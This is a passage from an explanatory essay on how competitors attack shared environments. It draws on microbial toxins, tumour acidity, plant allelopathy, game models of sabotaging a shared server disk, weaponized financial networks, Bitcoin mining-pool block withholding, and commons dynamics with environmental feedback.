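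It is hard to tell whether a microbe that takes up iron this way is feeding itself or starving its rivals. One clue that it is starving rivals is that it makes more siderophore than it needs. *Multi-omics analysis of interspecies interactions in a soil Streptomyces community* describes a soil bacterium that constantly makes large amounts of siderophore, even though it grows about as well on the same rich medium without making any. The study suggests that the surplus may have evolved to keep iron from competitors. That is plausible, but the bacterium might need that much siderophore in soil, where nutrients can be scarcer than in a rich laboratory medium.

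Rivals can also acquire the receptor. *Evolution of rhizobial siderophore utilization via accessory xeno-siderophore receptors* studied bacteria that live with soybean plants. Most strains in one group, *Bradyrhizobium*, make no siderophore of their own but have many receptors for other microbes' siderophores. When iron was short, a strain with eight receptors outcompeted a siderophore producer with two. So did a mutant of the producer that no longer made the siderophore but kept its receptors. Mutants that had lost the receptor for their own siderophore but still made it did worse than both, because they were changing the environment but could not use the siderophore they released. In later evolution experiments, these mutants became fitter through mutations in various other functions.

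### Acid around a tumour

Cells within one body can compete by the same means. Some tumour cells get their energy by breaking down sugar in a way that produces a lot of acid, and they tolerate acidity better than the normal cells around them. In 1996, Gatenby and Gawlinski published a model of how this could help a tumour to invade. It follows three quantities along a line running outward from the tumour's centre: the density of normal cells N, the density of tumour cells T, and the excess acid H. In its simplest form, the model is

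rate of change of N = r₁N(1 − N/K₁) − aHN

rate of change of T = r₂T(1 − T/K₂) + spread of tumour cells

rate of change of H = pT − cH + diffusion of acid

The first term in each cell equation describes ordinary growth. Normal cells multiply at rate r₁ when there are few of them and stop when they reach density K₁, and r₂ and K₂ play the same role for tumour cells. The term aHN is the rate at which acid kills normal cells. It rises in proportion to the amount of acid, and a measures how sensitive the cells are. Tumour cells can spread only where the normal cells have thinned out. In the acid equation, pT is the rate at which tumour cells produce acid, and cH is the rate at which the blood and tissue remove it. The acid also diffuses, so it reaches normal cells ahead of the tumour.

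Where the tumour has fully established itself, T equals K₂ and the acid settles at pK₂/c. Putting that into the equation for normal cells gives the fraction of them that survive,

N/K₁ = 1 − apK₂/(cr₁).

If the expression subtracted on the right is 0.4, 60% of the normal cells remain among the tumour cells. If it is 1 or more, none remain. The tumour therefore destroys more normal cells if it makes more acid, if the tissue clears acid more slowly, or if normal cells are more sensitive to acid or grow back more slowly.

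The equation for tumour cells has no term for death from acid, so in this form the model assumes the attacker's immunity without explaining it. The model predicts that strong enough acid kills normal cells before the tumour arrives, leaving a gap with no cells, and researchers have found such gaps at the edges of tumours. The undisturbed plates in the colicin experiment had a similar empty strip, where the toxin had stopped sensitive cells from growing but the producers had not yet moved in.

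A later extension of the model adds the extracellular matrix, the mesh of material between cells, which blocks a tumour until enzymes break it down. Production of these enzymes depends on contact between tumour and normal cells. A very acidic tumour kills so many normal cells that production stops and the matrix stays in place, so the tumour can't advance. Tumours therefore advance most effectively at an intermediate acidity. Even a tumour that tolerates the acid depends on the normal cells that the acid kills.

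### Where the protection runs out

A rival can adapt as well. In collections of *E. coli*, at least 35% of strains make a colicin, but resistance is also common. When researchers exposed strains to 20 types of colicin, 22% resisted all of them. Producers can respond by changing their toxin and antidote. According to one hypothesis, new colicins begin with a mutation that widens a strain's immunity, so that it survives the old toxin as well as its own new one. When experimenters introduced such strains into established populations of producers, they took over quickly, even when they started rare.

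The value of a plant toxin may depend on how unfamiliar it is to neighbouring plants. Kong and colleagues describe this "novel weapons" hypothesis, which grew out of research on spotted knapweed, a Eurasian plant that has invaded grasslands in the western United States. Many native plants there have not evolved tolerance to its chemicals. Invasive plants generally release little of their toxins among their original neighbours, which have had a long time to adapt, and much more in places they have invaded. But knapweed did not invade eastern American grasslands this way, so novelty alone does not guarantee success.

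Adaptation doesn't always help the residents. *The strength of interspecies interaction in a microbial community determines its susceptibility* introduced a colicin producer, at about 1% of the population, into microbial communities that had evolved in the laboratory and into their ancestors. In the ancestral community, the producer's advantage over susceptible *E. coli* was 2% per generation, which would double its relative numbers in about 35 generations. In the evolved communities, the advantage was 6% to 16%, which would double them in 4 to 12 generations.

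To study how the attacker changes, Gorter and colleagues kept its rivals from adapting. Their toxin producer was a laboratory strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and the rivals were three strains of the same species from cystic fibrosis patients. They spotted the producer onto soft agar containing one rival strain or none, let it grow for three days, and moved cells from each colony's edge to a new plate. They put the producer through ten such rounds but took the rival fresh from the freezer each time.

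Even against rivals that could not evolve resistance, inhibition rose in only one of three cases, but the producer's yield rose in every treatment. Evolved populations with stronger inhibition did not reliably have higher yields, and against one rival they tended to have lower yields. The producers apparently could become better competitors in other ways, perhaps by growing or spreading faster.

Gorter and colleagues sequenced six populations, three with greatly reduced inhibition and three with greatly increased inhibition. All six had acquired prophages, viruses whose DNA sits inside a bacterium's own, probably from the rivals or from other strains in the laboratory. The team had expected changes in toxin production but found no obvious ones. A prophage protects its host from infection by the same virus and close relatives, and it may also make the host's existing toxins more effective.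 An attacker can therefore gain protection by acquiring a virus, without mutations in its own genes.

Plants that aren't fully protected from their own toxins can harm their own kind. Eucalyptus is one example, and Kong and colleagues describe a similar decline in replanted walnut stands. Chemicals from fallen leaves and roots can also stop a forest's seedlings from growing up beneath their parents. A dead plant no longer uses water or light, but its decomposing remains can keep releasing toxins into the soil where the next generation grows. The meta-analysis of allelopathy that Kong and colleagues cite also found greater harm between more distantly related species. This would make sense if close relatives tend to share the producer's tolerance, although that tolerance is clearly incomplete in eucalyptus and walnut.

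### Weapons, signals or defences?

Treating these chemicals as weapons, as this account has so far, may be a human way of looking at them, according to *Microcins in Enterobacteriaceae* (Baquero, Lanza and colleagues, 2019), a review of small toxins from gut bacteria. Many could be signals, and others could defend territory that a colony already holds. A signal that stunts a neighbour is still an environmental attack, but the explanations give different predictions about when an organism will produce the chemical.

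One argument that toxins are defensive is that bacteria often produce them when growing slowly or not at all, as in a dense, established colony. Baquero and colleagues also cite experiments in which making an antibiotic did not help producers invade a sensitive population. But Chao and Levin found that colicin producers on agar became more common even when they started as one cell in a million, which counts against a purely defensive role for colicins. At the edge of a colony, attack and defence may differ little, because the toxin that keeps neighbours out also clears space for the colony to grow.

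Supporters of the signal hypothesis point out that microbes make less antibiotic than they could. Engineers have raised production several-fold in some species without slowing growth much, and low doses can affect other microbes without killing them. But antibiotics could still be weapons even if microbes limit production. In the three-strain experiment, the producer would have lasted longer if it had killed fewer sensitive cells, since those cells were holding back the resistant strain.

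Bhattacharya and colleagues tested whether a producer makes more toxin when it has a rival. They grew *Xenorhabdus koppenhoeferi*, a bacterium that infects insects, alone or with a competing species, and took samples after 4, 6, 12 and 24 hours. They detected the toxin only at 12 and 24 hours, when the cells were crowded, and found no more of it with the rival than without. This seems to be evidence against a targeted weapon, but the rival had already dropped to the limit of detection or below it by the fourth hour, so the producers may have had little competition left when they began to make toxin.

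The result also fits a weapon that responds to general signs of competition. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that the stress responses controlling bacteriocins often react to food shortage and cell damage, and rarely to heat or salt. A crowd of the producer's own kin would also run short of food, so it could trigger the same response.

Gorter and colleagues' rival-free colonies also bear on the signal hypothesis. These colonies consisted entirely of kin, which could still have used a signal among themselves, yet they became less able to inhibit other strains. This decline would be good evidence that the toxins are weapons if the genetic changes had been simpler. Most of the mutations affected quorum sensing, the chemical signalling by which bacteria respond to their own density, and they appeared both with and without a rival. Some of the lost toxicity could therefore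 be a side effect of changes in signalling.

The evidence on plants is weaker. Kong and colleagues report that plants also use chemicals to detect and identify their neighbours, and they think that signalling and suppression are probably inseparable. Roots of many target species grow away from an allelopathic plant, which may be a response to a warning as much as to an injury. They add that much of the early research on plant toxins was not rigorous enough to confirm, and they regard the knapweed work as the first compelling case of a plant invading by using toxins. *Resource competition in plant invasions* (Gioria and Osborne, 2014) cites a review of 150 papers on the impact of alien plants, fewer than 5% of which had confirmed whether the cause was competition for resources, toxins or something else.

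## How does a resource that every side needs change the incentive to attack?

Colicin producers carry an antidote to their own toxin, and tumour cells can live in the acid they make, but attackers have no such protection from some kinds of damage. If firm A's agent fills the server's disk to crash firm B's agent, A's agent will soon have nowhere to write its own files. The disk is a shared dependency, so an attack on it destroys part of what the attacker is fighting for. That ought to discourage attacks, but how much depends on the size of the loss, which side bears more of it, and what each side expects the other to do.

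### A model with two agents

A small model shows where the incentive changes. Its numbers are illustrative. Two agents share a resource worth 10 and split it equally in peace. An attack destroys a fraction d of the resource, and a lone attacker then takes 80% of what survives. If both attack, the damage happens twice and they split the remainder equally. The payoffs are

lone attacker: 8(1 − d)

victim of a lone attack: 2(1 − d)

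each agent, if both attack: 5(1 − d)²

The fraction d is the collateral damage, the part of a shared dependency's value to an agent that one attack destroys.

| Collateral damage (d) | Each agent in peace | Lone attacker | Victim of a lone attack | Each agent if both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

An agent does better by attacking a peaceful rival if 8(1 − d) is more than 5, that is, when d is below 0.375. It does better by hitting back at a rival that attacks if 5(1 − d)² is more than 2(1 − d), that is, when d is below 0.6.

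When d is below 0.375, each agent does better by attacking, whether or not the other does. At 0.2, for example, an agent can raise its payoff from 5 to 6.4 if its rival is peaceful, and from 1.6 to 3.2 if its rival attacks. Both therefore attack and get 3.2 each, although each would get 5 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to keep the peace is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

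When d is above 0.6, each agent does best by not attacking, whatever the other does. For example, when d is 0.7, an agent that is attacked keeps 0.6 if it doesn't retaliate and only 0.45 if it does.

Between 0.375 and 0.6, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is best if the other hunter does the same, and useless if he goes after a hare. The game has two stable outcomes, mutual peace and mutual attack, because in each one neither agent gains by being the first to change.

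Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on trust. Suppose an agent thinks its rival will attack with probability p. At d = 0.5, keeping the peace is worth 5 − 4p on average and attacking is worth 4 − 2.75p, so the agent should keep the peace unless p is above 80%. At d = 0.4, the threshold is only 25%. A slightly less fragile resource can therefore make peace much easier to break, even though neither agent wants to attack a peaceful rival in either case.

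The thresholds also depend on how much of the remainder a lone attacker can take. If its share were 60%, it would gain from attacking a peaceful rival only when d was below 0.17. If it could take all of the remainder, the limit would rise to 0.5. That is the maximum, because an agent that already has half of a resource can't gain by destroying more than half of it.

### More rivals, and agents that want to be ahead

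That limit of one half applies only when there are two agents. If n agents share the resource equally, an attacker that can disable the other n − 1 and keep whatever survives will gain as long as more than 1/n of the resource survives. With ten agents, the attacker could destroy 85% of a resource worth 10 and still increase its holding from 1 to 1.5. The contest for a fixed prize gave attackers the same incentive to cause area-wide damage, and that incentive remains here even though the damage shrinks the prize.

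Disabling only one of the nine rivals helps the bystanders as much as the attacker, as it did in that contest, so the attacker would gain only if the attack destroyed less than a tenth of the resource. A common dependency therefore protects well against targeted attacks when there are many rivals, but poorly against an attacker that can disable all the others at once.

Damage to the shared resource also deters an agent less if it cares about relative payoff. In the two-agent model, an agent that attacks alone ends up 6(1 − d) ahead of its rival, which is positive as long as any of the resource survives. An agent that is attacked and doesn't hit back ends up behind by the same amount. An agent that cares only about the difference will therefore always attack, however much of its own payoff it destroys. Even an agent with a milder rivalry, which counts each unit its rival holds as a loss of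 half a unit to itself, gains by attacking a peaceful rival until d reaches about 0.64, compared with 0.375 for an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

### When one side needs it less

So far, each attack has destroyed the same fraction of the resource's value for both agents. But suppose each attack destroys 20% of the resource's value to A and 70% of its value to B, perhaps because A keeps only temporary files on the server's disk and B keeps its customer records there.

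| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1.6, B gets 2.4 |
| A attacks | A gets 6.4, B gets 0.6 | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.45 |

A does better by attacking, whatever B does, and B does better by not attacking, whatever A does. A therefore attacks and B does not retaliate, which leaves A with 6.4 and B with 0.6.

But B's restraint makes sense only if the two will never meet again. Retaliating would lower B's payoff by just 0.15 and A's by 3.2. If A knew that B would retaliate, it would expect 3.2 from attacking and 5 from peace, so it would not attack. B's threat isn't credible, though, because once A has attacked, B is better off doing nothing. A reputation for retaliating anyway could therefore benefit B considerably.

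B could also pay A not to attack. A gains 1.4 from the attack and B loses 4.4, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off than the attack would. If B paid 2, for example, A would have 7 and B would have 3. But A can come back for another payment, and B has no way to hold A to the deal.

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) gives a general sociological account of this kind of power. Emerson objected to calling people or groups simply powerful, because someone who dominates one person may be subservient to another. In his theory, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence increases with how much B wants what A controls, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson measures power by the resistance A could overcome, so A has it even if A never demands anything. In the example above, A could extract almost 4.4 from B without damaging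 anything.

Emerson's dependent party needs something that the other party controls, whereas neither agent in the model supplies or owns the disk. But if A can damage the disk, it has power over B similar to a supplier's, because B can get what it needs only if A leaves the disk alone.

Emerson calls a relation balanced if both sides depend on each other equally, and he stresses that balance does not cancel power. Two casual friends and two inseparable ones may both have balanced relations, but the inseparable friends have far more control over each other. Similarly, in the model, equal dependence prevents attacks only if both sides have a lot to lose. The agents fight if d is 0.2 for both, and are at peace if it is 0.7 for both.

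A weaker party can do something about its position. Emerson's example is two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns deciding what to do. Then C moves in and makes friends with A but not B. A now has an alternative, and slowly comes to dominate B. Emerson's theory allows four ways to restore the balance:

- B loses interest in playing.
- B finds other playmates, who might include C.
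- B makes the relationship more valuable to A, for instance by giving A status.
- B cuts off A's alternatives, typically by forming a coalition with C so that A has to deal with both of them together.

For the firms on the server, the third of these could mean giving A a share of the revenue that B earns through the disk. B never wants to attack in the unequal example, so peace would hold if this raised A's collateral damage from 0.2 to a little over 0.375, even though A would still be less dependent on the disk than B.

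A private substitute makes its owner harder to deter from attacking, but also harder to bully, because the owner has more reason to retaliate. Suppose that d starts at 0.7 for both agents, and A buys a backup disk that recovers half of its losses. A's d falls to 0.35, which is low enough to make an attack worthwhile. If B buys such a backup in the unequal example, B's d also falls to 0.35, and retaliating becomes worthwhile because it leaves B with 2.1 instead of 1.3.

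The sources here provide little direct evidence for Emerson's theory. *An Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between Perceived Position Power and Task* surveyed 53 managers and found that those who depended more on others felt that their position gave them less power. That fits the theory, but the managers reported their own dependence and power, and the study did not test how they used their power.

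### Controlling the hub of a network

International relations scholars similarly disagree about whether needing the same things keeps states from attacking each other. The political scientist Joseph Nye argues that it does in cyberspace, where states with entangled economic and information systems are less likely to launch attacks that would also damage themselves. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that this view overlooks the shape of the networks states share. A global network tends to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

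Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. A group of European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a competitor, the First National City Bank of New York. SWIFT became something that almost nobody could do without. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. A bank that wants to leave has to persuade the banks it deals with to leave too.

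Cutting a rival off from a network like this is an environmental attack by blocking. Unlike filling a disk, it leaves the resource working for everyone else, so the attacker can suffer very little immediate collateral damage. A hub that everybody needs may therefore do little to restrain the state controlling it, because that state can deny access to one user at a time.

A state also needs suitable laws and agencies to do this. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States has exploited its position at the centre of the internet for surveillance but has not cut other states off. They give two reasons: it lacked the domestic institutions to do so, and several administrations believed that open networks served American interests better. Only the second reason is the kind of restraint Nye describes, and the case can't show which reason mattered more.

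Farrell and Newman also see limits to the strategy. The oil market has too many suppliers and buyers to offer a single point of control. States that have been targeted, or expect to be, look for alternatives. In 2014 Vladimir Putin said that sanctions were driving countries to reduce their dependence on the dollar, and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Farrell and Newman think the defection of European allies, who themselves control important parts of these networks, would be a greater danger to American power. If many users leave, the hub loses its value to the state that controls it, so the attacker eventually bears some of the damage.

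Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, accepts that weaponized interdependence is real but thinks commentators see it almost everywhere. Russia has had uneven results at best from using its gas pipelines to win concessions from its neighbours. Fears that China would exploit its position in medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic proved exaggerated. Many attempts fail because the targets anticipate them and protect themselves.

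Drezner expects states to use this form of coercion more often, including against their allies, because it costs the sender less than ordinary trade sanctions and doesn't require help from other countries. But he sees little change in what makes targets give in. American financial sanctions had not produced concessions from Iran or Venezuela when he wrote. In the model's terms, a low d explains why a state attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that the victim will give in.

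In his account, states become vulnerable because a central power that has never exploited its position seems safe to depend on. Others join the network and become more dependent, which makes the position more tempting to exploit. The United States held a central position in finance long before it made much use of it, and Treasury officials at first resisted financial sanctions as counterproductive. Years of peace over a shared resource are therefore weak evidence that the resource is keeping the peace, because the stronger side may not have noticed its advantage.

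### Mining pools that sabotage each other

States differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of a shared dependency. The effect is easier to isolate in Bitcoin mining, because the rules are public and the payoffs are in money. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a common ledger of payments. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of payments by solving a puzzle through trial and error, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The system adjusts the puzzle's difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, so that one block appears every ten minutes on average, regardless of how much computing power the miners use.

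A small miner may wait years to win, so miners join pools that share their income in proportion to each member's work. To measure that work, a pool asks its members to send in near misses, which are much more common than full solutions. This makes possible a block withholding attack, in which a miner joins a pool, sends in its near misses and throws away any full solution it finds. The pool pays the saboteur a share of its income and gets nothing in return. The saboteur can't use the solution either, because it fits only the pool's block.

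For a single miner, this sabotage is spite, because it earns less than honest mining. *The Miner's Dilemma* (Eyal, 2014) analyzes the case where a pool sends some of its miners to infiltrate another. The infiltrators collect pay from the victim but discard the solutions they find. This reduces the number of blocks found, so the system makes the puzzle easier, and the attacker's remaining miners find blocks more often.

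In Eyal's model, a pool always gains by attacking if no other pool attacks. The table applies his equations to two pools that each have 20% of all mining power, with everyone else mining independently. Income per miner is set at 100 when neither pool attacks.

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Miners outside both pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only pool 1 attacks | 101.1 | 91.5 | 102.5 |
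| Both attack | 92.8 | 92.8 | 104.8 |

The two mining pools face a prisoner's dilemma in which attacking alone gains little and mutual attacks lose much more. Pool 1 gains about 1% by sending 12% of its miners to infiltrate pool 2, but both pools lose about 7% once pool 2 does the same. Bystanders gain more than the attacker does, as they can in other contests.

The bystanders' gain also shows that these attacks destroy less than they seem to. The system still produces a block every ten minutes and pays out the same number of new bitcoins for each, so whatever the pools lose goes to miners outside them. If equal pools did nearly all the mining, few miners would be left outside to gain. Under Eyal's formula for equal pools, the pools' losses would then shrink to almost nothing, though they would still waste a good part of their computing power on sabotage.

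A pool's size changes the result, much as unequal dependence did in the two-agent model. Eyal found that a pool with a strict majority of all mining power earns more when two pools attack each other than when neither attacks. A pool refrains from attacking only if the other has more than about 80%. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of Bitcoin* (2017) describes a later variant, the fork after withholding attack, in which the larger of two pools can consistently win, so only the smaller pool has good reason to want peace.

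### Why the pools seemed to leave each other alone

Eyal noted that reports of such attacks were rare in 2014, even though miners in a pool under long attack would notice their income falling. He attributed this to the pools interacting every day. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two pools can refrain from attacking because each knows that the other would retaliate. *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains*, a 2024 review, still describes pools that attack each other in these terms.

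A pool can detect an attack when its members submit many near misses but too few full solutions. But it can't easily identify which members are responsible, and this weakens the threat of retaliation. An attacker can use many small miners, each expected to find a full solution only once a year, and replace them every month, so that no pool could distinguish them from honest miners who had been unlucky. With only two large pools, the victim could guess who was attacking, but with more pools it might retaliate against the wrong one. Eyal therefore considered the peace unstable.

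Reports may also be rare because some attacks were too small to notice, or because a gain of 1% was not worth the trouble. Pool fees reduce the gain further. Under Eyal's equations, an attack is profitable only if the attacker's share of all mining power is larger than the victim's fee rate. Fees at the time ran up to 3%, which would have deterred the smallest pools but not the large ones.

A pool might also attack to look better than a competitor. The attack lowers both pools' income for the two weeks until the difficulty adjusts. In the example with two pools of 20%, the attacker's miners would earn 1.3% less and the victim's nearly 11% less. Miners who compare pools might then move from the victim to the attacker. The attack pays off only after those two weeks, when the puzzle becomes easier or new members arrive.

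If attacks did become common, miners could leave the open pools, which anyone can join, and form closed ones with people they trust. This could hurt the large pools, which all rely on open membership, but Eyal thought it might be good for Bitcoin as a whole, because closed pools would probably be smaller, and large pools concentrate control of the ledger in a few hands. For the same reason, he doubted that the community would want a technical fix, such as sending miners test puzzles with known solutions to catch those who withhold solutions.

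### What a stake in the coin protects

A resource that every side needs discourages only attacks that would damage it. Bitcoin miners, for example, all depend on the coin's price because their rewards are in bitcoins. This dependence does little to deter block withholding, which takes income from other pools without much effect on the price.

Anyone with most of Bitcoin's mining power could attack its ledger by ignoring other miners' blocks and rewriting recent payments, for example to spend the same coins twice. For one day in June 2014, a pool called GHash.IO produced more than half of all blocks. It did not exploit this majority, and after protests from other users it reduced its share and promised to stay below 50%. Its own stake in Bitcoin may have deterred it, but so may the protests, or its managers may never have considered an attack.

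A miner's stake in a coin can be large, because mining is profitable only with specialised machines. The more an attack would lower the coin's price, the less reason its miners have to attack. Suppose a miner owns machines worth 100 that are useless for anything else, and could steal 60 by rewriting the ledger. If the theft halved the coin's price and the value of the machines with it, the miner would still come out 10 ahead. If the price collapsed completely, the miner would lose 40 overall.

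The economist Eric Budish makes this argument in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018) and also points out its weakness. If the coin is safe only because an attack would make it collapse, someone who wants it to collapse can bring that about by attacking. An attacker might have bet on a fall in the price, or might simply want to destroy the currency. The stake also doesn't deter anyone who rents the machines or can use them for something else afterwards.

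Managers of large pools are another exception, because they direct machines that mostly belong to other people. A manager could in principle attack with a hundred units of equipment while owning only a few. Members can leave once they notice the attack, but that may not happen until the payments have been rewritten.

### Misjudged harm, small shares and last rounds

All these calculations assume that the attacker knows what its attack will destroy. If an agent in the two-agent model believes that d is 0.3 when it is really 0.5, it expects an attack to raise its payoff from 5 to 5.6, but it ends up with 4. If both agents make this mistake, they end up with 1.25 each. Real attackers also misjudge the damage. According to Drezner, the Trump administration's measures threatened to bankrupt the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, an outcome the administration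 had neither expected nor intended. He also cites a 2010 dispute in which China withheld rare earths from Japan. This seems to have worked at the time, but in the long run it weakened China's ability to apply such pressure.

A mistake in the other direction can keep the peace. If d is really 0.2 but both agents believe it is 0.5, neither has a reason to attack as long as it trusts the other. The peace lasts only until one of them learns how little it would lose by attacking.

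An agent may also know exactly how much damage it does to a shared resource and do it anyway, because it bears so little of the loss. Suppose that 100 agents share equally in a resource worth 10,000, and each can gain 1 by an act that destroys 50. The agent that acts loses only 0.5, so it gains 0.5 overall. If all 100 do the same, each gains 1 and loses 50. The other agents may not respond to any single act, because a loss of 0.5 from a holding of 100 is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. Many agents can therefore degrade a resource they all depend on without any of them deciding to attack it.

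If the threat of retaliation keeps the peace, the agents must also expect to keep interacting. Take the two-agent model at d = 0.2, and suppose that after one attack both sides attack in every later round. The first attacker gets 6.4 in that round and 3.2 in each later round, instead of 5 in every round. Keeping the peace is better for an agent that values a payoff in the next round at least 44% as much as the same payoff now. If both agents know which round is the last, both attack in it because no retaliation can follow. Holding back in the round before would not prevent those attacks, so both attack then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

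A last round does no such harm when d is above 0.375, because an agent that trusts its rival then has no reason to attack, even if they will never meet again. But this holds only while both agents still need the resource. If A is about to move its business to another server but will still compete with B for the same customers, A can destroy the whole of the old disk without losing anything it needs, like the retreating army that burns the crops.

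## What happens when the damage builds up and comes back on everyone?

An agent that stays on the old disk has to work with whatever earlier attacks have left of it. In the two-agent model, an attack destroyed a fixed fraction of a resource, and the calculation did not follow what happened afterwards. Many real environments wear down gradually through many small acts and recover when those acts stop. As the environment changes, so does the behaviour that benefits an agent most, and a population can overshoot in both directions before it settles, if it settles at all.

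### A cycle of damage and repair

A tragedy of the commons occurs when people acting in their own interest wear out something they all use and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) asked what happens if the damage then changes everyone's incentives. In one of their examples, many people refuse vaccination, diseases break out again, and the outbreaks change the incentive to vaccinate.

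Their model follows x, the share of agents that show restraint, and n, the state of the environment they all share, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). In a full environment the agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Two restrained agents get 3 each and two unrestrained ones get 1 each. When the two types meet, the unrestrained agent gets 5 and the restrained one gets nothing. In a depleted environment the two behaviours trade payoffs, so restraint pays better whatever the other agent does. With these payoffs, the model is

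ε × rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

rate of change of n = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

In the first equation, 1 − 2n is positive when the environment is less than half full, so restraint spreads, and negative when it is more than half full, so restraint declines. The factor 1 + x is the size of the gap between the two behaviours' payoffs when the environment is empty or full. In the second equation, restrained agents repair the environment and the others damage it, and θ is the speed of repair relative to the speed of damage. The factors x(1 − x) and n(1 − n) slow changes in x and n, respectively, near 0 and 1. When ε is small, behaviour changes much faster than the environment.

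Weitz and colleagues ran the model with θ = 2 and ε = 0.1. The table uses the same values, starting with one third of the agents restrained and the environment 20% full.

| Point in the cycle | Restrained agents (x) | Environment (n) | Change in x over the next 0.1 time units | Change in n over the next 0.1 time units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 0.2 | +0.18 | 0 |
| Recovery | 99.4% | 0.5 | 0 | +0.05 |
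| Peak | 33% | 0.8 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Decline | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.025 |

Each change is the rate at that point multiplied by the time step of 0.1. At the start, restrained agents do better than unrestrained ones, so restraint spreads quickly. Over three steps, the share of restrained agents rises from 33% to 51%, 74% and then 93%, while the environment only improves from 0.20 to 0.23. It then recovers more slowly. When the environment reaches 0.5, restrained agents no longer do better, but hardly any unrestrained agents are left, and they need time to multiply before they do noticeable damage. The environment therefore keeps improving until it reaches 0.8. The same delay works in the other direction as the environment declines, and the population returns to where it started.

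The two equations have a point of balance, with one third of the agents restrained and the environment half full. A population that starts exactly there stays there. Any other mixed population circles that point forever, without spiralling in or out.

This perfect loop depends on the symmetry of the payoffs. Weitz and colleagues also let the payoffs in the depleted environment (marked 0) differ freely from those in the full one (marked 1). R is what two restrained agents each get, P is what two unrestrained agents each get, and when the types meet, the unrestrained agent gets T and the restrained one gets S. As long as restraint still wins in the depleted environment and loses in the full one, the swings grow if

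(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀).

In one example, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.17, so the swings grow and the population spends longer and longer near each extreme. In another, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.63, so the swings die out and the environment settles at an intermediate state. The term S₀ − P₀ on the right is the advantage of holding back in a ruined environment while everyone else carries on as before. So a large reward for the first agents to stop makes the commons easier to save.

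Without that reward, the model predicts that the environment collapses permanently. If restraint in a depleted environment benefits an agent only when others show it too, as in a stag hunt, the population ends up with no restrained agents and no resources, even if almost everyone was restrained at first. Agents gain by giving up restraint while the environment is full, and once it has collapsed, no agent gains by resuming restraint alone.

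The model does not distinguish an attack from ordinary overuse. It applies to an environmental attack only if the damage reaches everyone, including the attacker.

### When agents live with their own damage

Hauert, Saade and McAvoy (2018), in *Asymmetric evolutionary games with environmental feedback*, find it unsurprising that restraint survives in this model, since Weitz and colleagues assumed that it is the better strategy in a poor environment. Hauert and colleagues' own conservation game doesn't make that assumption. Each agent occupies its own patch and receives a benefit e if the patch is rich. Cooperators incur a cost c to maintain rich patches and restore poor ones at rate λ. Defectors incur no cost but degrade rich patches at rate λρ, where ρ is the ratio of the damage rate to the repair rate. When an agent reproduces, its offspring takes over the patch of a randomly chosen agent.

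Cooperators persist, however few there are at first, if

λ > cσ/(e − c),

where σ is the rate at which agents reproduce regardless of their patches. With e at 3 and both c and σ at 1, the threshold is 0.5. When damage and repair were equally fast, cooperators died out at a λ of 0.4, settled at half the population at 1, and took over completely at 2.

Speed matters because an agent benefits from a restored patch only until someone else's offspring replaces it. A higher background rate of reproduction shortens that time, so doubling σ doubles the threshold. Similarly, fast damage can help cooperators because defectors then spend more of their lives on patches they have ruined. At a λ of 0.4, cooperators could take over if defectors ruined patches five times as fast as cooperators restored them, but only if cooperators started as a large enough share of the population. They succeeded from a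 starting share of 57% and failed from 54%.

Hauert and colleagues also reversed the roles, so that agents exploited their own patches to help their partners. In one example, an exploiter gains 1 by helping while on a rich patch but loses 1 on a poor one. Exploiters persisted when λ was below 1, because the slow damage let them collect the benefits first and leave a poor patch to whoever came next. Sometimes they persisted in an endless cycle with agents that did not exploit. When their patches deteriorated faster, exploiters died out in all but a small range of conditions.

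The researchers compare this version to blooms of toxic algae. While the algae are scarce, the toxin benefits the cells that make it. Once they are common, the toxin removes predators for all the algae, including those that make none, so selection turns against using resources to produce it.

*Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, 2026) models a separate environment for each connection between two agents, rather than one for the whole population or one for each agent. A connection is either rich, which favors defection, or depleted, which favors cooperation. Cooperation tends to make a depleted connection rich again. In one set of simulations, 1,000 agents all interacted with each other. Populations that started with 20% cooperators or fewer approached complete defection, while those that started with 40% or more approached complete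 cooperation.

Connecting each agent to only a few others removed this dependence on the starting point. In a random network of 10,000 agents with ten connections each, cooperation grew even when only 1% of agents cooperated at the start. With four connections each, the population moved towards an intermediate level of cooperation. Sparse networks can also suppress the oscillations that occur when everybody interacts. This may be because cooperators with few neighbours form clusters that protect them from defectors, an effect that earlier network research had established.

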